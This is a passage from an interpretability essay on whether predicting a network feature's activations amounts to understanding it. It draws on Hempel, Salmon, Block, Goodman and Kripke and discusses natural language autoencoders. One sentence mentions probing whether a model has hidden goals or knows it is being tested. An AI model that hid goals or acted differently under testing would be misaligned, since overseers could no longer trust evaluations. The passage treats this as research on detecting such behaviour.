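The study also doesn't show how well the student network predicts what people can learn. The grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the network's test, so nobody knows whether they could have learned the rejected ones. The student was an earlier version of the teacher and shared much of its way of representing chess, an advantage no person has. The grandmasters predicted moves rather than activations, so they may have learned to find AlphaZero's moves without being able to tell when the feature is active.

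### What a person gains from a simulator they cannot follow

Suppose a model reads a feature's exemplars and predicts its activations almost perfectly, but nobody can work out how. The predictions are of little use to anyone who can run the network, because running it gives the exact activations with less compute. They are more useful to someone who has the exemplars but can't run the network. That person can use them to find passages that probably activate the feature, but can't foresee where the model's predictions will be wrong.

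The simulator's success shows that the feature follows some regularity in the text, so it can help researchers decide which features deserve human attention. A verbal label would ordinarily let a person work out new cases without the simulator. People can't use a label this way if it makes no sense to them, however high its score, and Choi and colleagues feared that trained simulators might need such labels.

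A simulator could also help people learn to predict the feature themselves. Researchers could use it to find pairs of similar passages that it predicts will produce different activations, then run the network to check these predictions. The grandmasters similarly learned from worked examples, and Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it responds. Testing people before and after such teaching, with a comparison group that studies random examples, would show whether they had learned the feature or only had access to a model that could predict it.

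## Does predicting a feature amount to understanding it?

Hase and Bansal treated successful prediction as a sign of understanding, and most feature tests rely on the same assumption. Since the 1940s, philosophers of science have argued about a related question, whether predicting an event is the same as explaining it. Their arguments apply to features once it is clear what the observer should understand. A person might want to know why a feature fires on one passage and not another, what it does to the network's output, or why training produced it. A test of predicted activations gives evidence only about when and why the feature fires.

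### The case for yes

People often judge understanding by how someone handles new cases. A teacher can check whether a child understands "even number" by trying numbers that weren't in the lesson. A child who has only memorised 2, 4, 6 and 8 will fail at 38. On this view, understanding is an ability, and a simulatability test with held-out inputs measures it directly. An observer who has studied "don't stop" and "can't stop", and then correctly predicts that the feature will not activate on "bus stop", has passed the same kind of test.

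Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the classic argument that explanation and prediction have the same structure. One of their examples is a thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury first drops and then rises, because the glass tube warms and expands before the mercury does, and the mercury then expands more than the glass. In their model, an explanation is a deduction. From particular conditions $C_1, \dots, C_k$ and general laws $L_1, \dots, L_r$, a statement $E$ of the event follows:

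$$C_1, \dots, C_k,\; L_1, \dots, L_r \;\vdash\; E$$

Suppose that a feature fires on "stop" whenever "don't" or "can't" comes before it, and that a passage contains "don't stop". An observer can deduce from these two facts that the feature fires on the passage. The same deduction is a prediction if the observer makes it before running the network and an explanation if the observer makes it afterward.

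Hempel and Oppenheim also argued that an explanation is incomplete if nobody could have used it to predict the event. A burst tyre does not fully explain why a car overturned, because many cars with burst tyres stay upright. Likewise, no simulator could use the label "words that matter in their context" to predict which other passages a feature fires on, even if the label sounds like a reason why it fired on one. This is a good argument for rejecting labels that fail a prediction test.

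The reverse claim, that every good prediction also explains, is much weaker. Even in Hempel and Oppenheim's model, the laws must be true and the deduction must depend on them, so an observer who guesses correctly or matches passages by feel has explained nothing. Hempel later left the claim open. The model also covers only laws without exceptions, whereas most feature labels are rules of thumb. It has nevertheless had an extraordinary influence on the modern debate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*.

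The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who defined simulatability for machine learning) argued that people can understand something without having an explanation. According to Khalifa's *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Lipton identified understanding with the knowledge that explanations provide, such as knowledge of causes or of how different things fit together. People who get this knowledge in another way can therefore understand without an explanation. For example, someone who watches a mechanical model of the solar system may grasp why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, yet be unable to put it into words. A scientist may have the same wordless knowledge of what makes a complicated machine behave as it does. Lipton also drew on Thomas Kuhn's idea that scientists learn from worked examples which new problems resemble the old ones.

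Paulo and Belrose's definition of an interpretable feature fits this view because it requires an intuitive grasp, not a label. Their intruder test measures whether people can tell the passages apart, but it doesn't establish that they do so by grasping a meaning. Lipton's cases close only part of this gap. His mechanical model shows which movements cause which, whereas four activating passages show only that they belong together. The passages are closer to Kuhn's worked examples, so a good score is better evidence that the observer knows how the passages fit together than that the observer knows what makes the feature fire.

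Khalifa accepts Lipton's cases but argues that a good explanation would always provide more understanding. Suppose two observers predict the "together" neuron from Section 2 equally well, but only one can explain that "get" must come before "together". That observer has everything the other has, plus a rule that other people can use and check.

Khalifa also doubts that an explanation needs words. Someone who flips a switch to show a colleague what starts and stops a device is explaining it with gestures, as one might in sign language. By the same reasoning, an observer who underlines "get" and "together" in every passage has explained the neuron without writing a sentence. This brings Paulo and Belrose closer to their opponents, because the important question becomes whether the observer can show someone else what matters, in words or otherwise. Lawler notes in *Understanding, explanation,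 and intelligibility* that philosophers still disagree about whether understanding always involves an explanation.

### An observer that looks up the answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour without any intelligence. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this for every new sentence. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence in its replies is that of its programmers.

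The equivalent for a feature is a table that stores its activation on every possible passage. The table would predict perfectly, but few people would say that it understands the feature. It would also be impossible to build, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{300}$ passages of 64 tokens. Block considers the same objection to his machine, which might need $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is.

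This reply works against the view that understanding a feature simply means predicting it. It is much weaker against the view that prediction is evidence of understanding, because a lookup table that fits in a real computer covers almost none of the possible passages. Such a table will fail on new held-out passages unless it has some way to generalise.

The word look-up table from Section 7 generalises because it predicts from each word alone. If a feature fires on one word regardless of context, the table predicts it correctly everywhere. The table still understands nothing, but a person who reads its one large entry learns exactly when the feature fires. So Block's machine seems empty because each stored line applies to only one conversation, not simply because it stores answers.

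Even a short label can work as a look-up table. Seven tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry about $7 \times \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 109$ bits, enough to encode the yes-or-no answers for 100 test passages if the label writer and the simulator share a code. A writer who has never seen the test passages cannot do this, which is another reason to withhold them from the writer.

Another of Block's examples is harder to deal with. A person plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The play is brilliant on both boards, but the copier contributes none of it. Similarly, an observer who secretly ran the network and reported its activations would be right on any held-out set, however varied. The experimenter can detect this only by knowing how the observer gets its answers, and Block reaches the same conclusion about intelligence in general. Most tests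 make copying difficult because the simulator has only a label or exemplars. But a very capable simulator might repeat much of the network's computation on its own, as it would probably have to for the "reputation" feature in Section 8.

### The barometer

A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but it does not explain the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both, and pushing the needle down would not start a storm. Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, gives a similar example. Long before Newton, sailors knew that the tides follow the position and phase of the moon and could use this pattern, but they rightly believed they didn't understand why the tides rise and fall.

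Suppose a feature fires on the word "insulin". In a collection of health articles, nearly every passage with "insulin" also contains "glucose", because both words come up in discussions of diabetes. The label "passages that mention glucose" will then do very well at detection, even though only "insulin" affects the feature.

An experimenter can find out which of the two words the feature responds to by altering the input. The feature keeps firing when the experimenter deletes "glucose", but stops when they replace "insulin" with "aspirin". A wider set of held-out passages would also help, but only if some contained one word without the other. Researchers can run a network again with one word changed, which meteorologists can't do with the weather. Ma and colleagues tested supposed reasoning features in a similar way (see Section 6).

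Hempel and Oppenheim could answer that the link between "glucose" and the feature is not a law, since it would fail in a baking magazine. However, Salmon argues that deducing something even from a true law may not explain it. A person can use the gas law to deduce how much air someone blew into an air mattress from its pressure, volume and temperature. But the pressure afterwards does not explain the earlier blowing, because effects do not explain their causes, even when we can infer the causes from them.

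Researchers who study features also make inferences of this kind. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used features' effects to find prompts that activate those features. The effects were good evidence of which inputs activate a feature, but they did not explain why those inputs do.

### Rules that agree on every example so far

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that examples alone cannot determine a rule. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

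The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) suggests how two observers can make the same predictions about a feature but understand it differently. If all the exemplars are about espresso, roasted beans and cafés, and the active word is always "coffee", one observer might conclude that the feature responds to the drink and another that it responds to words beginning with "coff". Their predictions would match on passages like these but differ on one that mentions a coffin.

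In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a paper about systems that describe a network's internal states in words, Šekrst and Geld (2026) give the example of an internal state that appears whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. The state might stand for Texas, for just these three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. Two new inputs are enough to distinguish these possibilities.

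| City in the passage | Rule: Texas | Rule: only the three cities | Rule: large southern cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Amarillo, a smaller city in Texas | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Atlanta | Silent | Silent | Fires |

Choosing inputs on which the candidate rules disagree is much more efficient than collecting more passages about Houston. It cannot eliminate every rule, because someone can always invent another, such as "Texas, except in poems". But random held-out inputs do limit how wrong a surviving rule can be. If a rule is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the chance that it gets $n$ random inputs right is

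$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A rule that is wrong 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of making 300 correct predictions in a row. A rule that passes this test is therefore probably wrong only rarely, or only on kinds of input that the sample did not include. For rare features, the experimenter has to test the rule separately on activating passages and on near misses, because even a rule that the feature never fires is almost always right on ordinary text.

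Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have already used successfully in many predictions, such as "green". This is less convincing for features because, if Hewitt and colleagues are right that machine concepts differ from human ones, a rule that seems contrived to people may describe a feature correctly. For example, "dog faces and cupcakes" sounds contrived, but it describes one neuron better than "dog faces" or "cupcakes" alone.

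The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a different problem about rules in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. In his example, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57. If they have always meant addition by "plus", the answer should be 125. But they may have meant "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All their earlier answers fit both rules. How they would answer now doesn't settle what they meant either, because people can make mistakes.

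Anyone can find out what a feature does on a new input by running the network. But the activations don't show whether firing on "coffin" is an error by a coffee feature or correct behaviour by a "coff" feature. A prediction test doesn't need to settle this. The label "words beginning with 'coff'" scores higher because it predicts the activations better. The question matters to someone who wants to claim that the feature represents coffee, and interventions can help answer it. If turning the feature up makes the network write about espresso, the later layers seem to use it as a coffee signal, and firing on "coffin" looks more like an error.

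*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that SAE features are also not the only way to decompose a model's activity, so they are underdetermined as mechanisms. One SAE might have a feature for coffee where another has separate features for hot drinks and caffeine. An observer could learn to predict all three features perfectly without learning which SAE, if either, describes how the network works.

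### The right answer for the wrong reason

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof, and a commission of experts apparently confirmed the ability. As Šekrst and Geld recount, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse was responding to small changes in the questioner's posture.

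An observer in a feature test can succeed in a similar way even when the label is accurate. Suppose the label is "feathers", but the observer ignores it and picks the brighter of two photographs. If the activating photographs happen to be brighter, the observer scores well, and its success is wrongly attributed to the label. In the barometer case, the observer does use the label, but the label names the wrong cause. The shuffled labels in Section 7 are a control much like Pfungst's.

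An intervention can mislead too. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which editing a direction inside a network changes its answer through a route the network did not use before the edit. The direction combines a part that tracks the concept but has no connection to the output with a part that affects the output but is normally dormant.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let $u_c$ be the direction that tracks the concept and $u_d$ the dormant one, both of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose the internal states on two prompts differ only by $\delta u_c$. The researcher works with the combined direction $v = (u_c + u_d)/\sqrt{2}$ and moves one prompt's state along it until it matches the other prompt's position on $v$. The difference along $v$ is $\delta/\sqrt{2}$, so the edit adds

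$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\, v = \frac{\delta}{2}\,(u_c + u_d)$$

The state has now moved by $\delta/2$ along $u_d$, which affects the output even though the two prompts never differed in that direction. The answer changes as the researcher predicted, but the network did not use this route to reach its original answer. The researcher can detect this by checking whether the state ever varies along $u_d$ on ordinary inputs. The opposite error is also possible, because if a network has two routes to the same answer, removing a feature it uses may leave the answer unchanged.

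### What stricter accounts would add to a test

Salmon imagines Laplace's demon, a being that can predict everything because it knows every law of nature and the complete state of the universe at one moment. He asks whether its knowledge would still lack something. Anyone with a copy of a neural network is in much the same position toward its features. The weights and the rules of calculation determine every activation exactly, yet researchers still want to know what the features mean.

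Salmon argues that understanding requires knowledge of causes as well as regularities. But a person with the weights has access to the causes too, since every activation results from calculations that anyone can inspect. This person still lacks an account that a human mind can use.

Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon through a theory that is intelligible to them, which means roughly that they can see its characteristic consequences without calculating them exactly. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see at once that heating a closed container will raise the pressure. A test based on this idea would let the observer study the label and then ask whether a change to the text, such as replacing "get together" with "put together", would raise or lower the activation. The observer would have only a few seconds to answer and no computer.

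This would exclude both an observer who secretly runs the network and a person who relies on a simulator they cannot follow. Because intelligibility depends on a person's skills, the participants should be the people who will use the label. But someone with the "glucose" label could answer all the questions quickly and easily and still get many of them wrong.

In James Woodward's account, an explanation lets a person answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The relevant changes are interventions, in which an experimenter changes one factor without disturbing the others. The "glucose" label fails when the experimenter deletes a word. Section 8 described a test of this kind, in which people judged how covering a patch would change a unit's activation. Under Woodward's account, such tests would also include changes inside the network.

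Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment that could serve as a template for a simulatability test. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In such a test, an observer would have to predict the new answer before the researchers made the swap. An observer who knew only that the feature fires on Texan cities might not know whether the model uses it to choose a capital. The test also measures degrees of understanding, because an observer may answer many what-if questions correctly or only a few.

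Alison Hills holds that understanding why something is true requires the ability to handle reasons. People with this ability can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, do the same in similar cases, and find the reason for a given fact. A test could require the observer to explain a feature to a second person who has seen no exemplars, and then measure how well that person predicts the feature's activations.

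Gu and colleagues' comparison of images with one-sentence descriptions (Section 5) is close to this test, but uses a model instead of people. The descriptions lost some of what the images showed, so a test based on Hills's account would probably put observers at a disadvantage if they know more than they can put into words. Khalifa's point about gestures suggests a more lenient version, in which observers may also underline words or choose examples for the second person.

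The test should not rely on the observer's explanation of their own choices. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld cite, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs afterwards. Many participants did not notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. It is safer to ask the observer which words made the feature fire on a passage, because the experimenter can check the answer by changing those words. This check shows whether the observer's reason is true of the feature, but the observer may have used a different reason when making the prediction.

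We don't have to choose one of these accounts to set a single threshold for understanding. Khalifa treats understanding as a matter of degree, so even students who have memorized a correct explanation understand a little. An observer might predict a feature's activity well on ordinary passages, predict less well how changing words affects it, and know nothing about its role in the network. Three separate scores would describe that observer better than a single verdict on whether they understand the feature.

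### Natural language autoencoders

Šekrst and Geld's main argument is about natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn a network's internal state into readable text and check the text by reconstruction. Anthropic researchers introduced them in 2026. An NLA has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives the state $h$ at one point in a text and writes a description of four or five short fragments. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original state. Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can produce a state $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained,

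$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average state. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a system that always returns the average scores 0. NLAs for three Claude models reached about 0.6 to 0.8.

Reconstruction does not require readable text. To keep the descriptions in ordinary English, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude, then penalised it for moving too far from that style.

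Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify a state without explaining it. Suppose an NLA describes a state as one that fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only those example words to find the state, in which case removing the claim about softening bad news wouldn't worsen the reconstruction. Adding a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, wouldn't worsen it either, as long as the wording didn't change the reconstructed state. A claim is rewarded for bringing the reconstructed state closer to the original, whether or not the claim is true.

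Anthropic's own results partly support this. Removing a single true claim about the input text from a description damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing false claims on a related subject did more damage than removing unrelated ones, so a false claim can still help the reconstruction if its subject is related. Both patterns were noisy, and the rate of invented details did not fall during training. The experiment did not cover claims about what the model was doing with a state, so it can't show how often those are false.

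The Anthropic researchers also tested NLA descriptions by changing the model's state. One NLA described a state as a plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, reconstructed a state from each version, and shifted the model's state by the difference between them. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which is good evidence that the state influences the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept such checks but point out that they are least available where people most want to use NLAs, such as for finding out whether a model has hidden goals or believes it is being tested. A state that differs between tests and ordinary use might represent this belief, or only the artificial style of test prompts.

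A feature label faces a stricter test than an NLA description in one respect, because it has to work on passages its writer has never seen, while the description only has to identify one state at one point in a text. But an unsupported claim can survive in a label too. If the simulator marks the same words either way, the label "'sorry' and 'unfortunately', used to soften bad news" gets the same simulation score without its second half. Prediction on new inputs supports only the part of the label that helped make the predictions.

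Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the two parts of a description separately and marking any claim about a state's role as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. They suggest a check that takes little effort and uses the same editing method as the rhyming experiment. The researcher changes the claim about the state's role and reconstructs the state again. If the reconstruction stays the same, its score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, the researcher can shift the model's state by the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. They would require more checking when a mistaken explanation could do more harm.

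### Understanding a feature without predicting when it fires

An observer may know what a feature does but not when it fires, as with the "reputation" feature in Section 8. This observer surely understands something about the feature, but can also predict what will happen when an experimenter turns it up. The example therefore shows that a person can understand a feature's role without being able to predict its activations, but not that a person can understand a feature without being able to predict anything about it.

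Salmon offers a better challenge, using the case of soldiers who developed leukaemia after watching an atomic bomb test at close range in 1957. Exposure to the radiation helps to explain a soldier's illness. Yet an exposed soldier's chance of developing leukaemia was much less than one in 100, so the best prediction for any one of them was that he would not. For Salmon, the radiation explains the illness, even though the illness was improbable, because it made the illness more likely and a causal process connects the two.

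A feature could work the same way. Suppose it fires only on passages about lawsuits, but on just one in 200 of them, depending on some detail that nobody has identified. If one passage in 50 is about lawsuits, the feature fires on one passage in 10,000 overall. An observer who knows that it fires only on lawsuit passages has found a factor that makes firing 50 times more likely. But for each lawsuit passage, the observer should still predict that the feature won't fire.

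How well this observer scores depends on the test. With the label "lawsuits", detection on equal numbers of activating and random passages would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.99, because the label fits every activating passage and only about 2 percent of the others. Over a large sample of ordinary text, the label's precision is 0.005, and the approximation in Section 2 gives a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.07$. The observer knows one cause of the firing but is missing another, which the experimenter could look for by comparing lawsuit passages that activate the feature with similar ones that don't.
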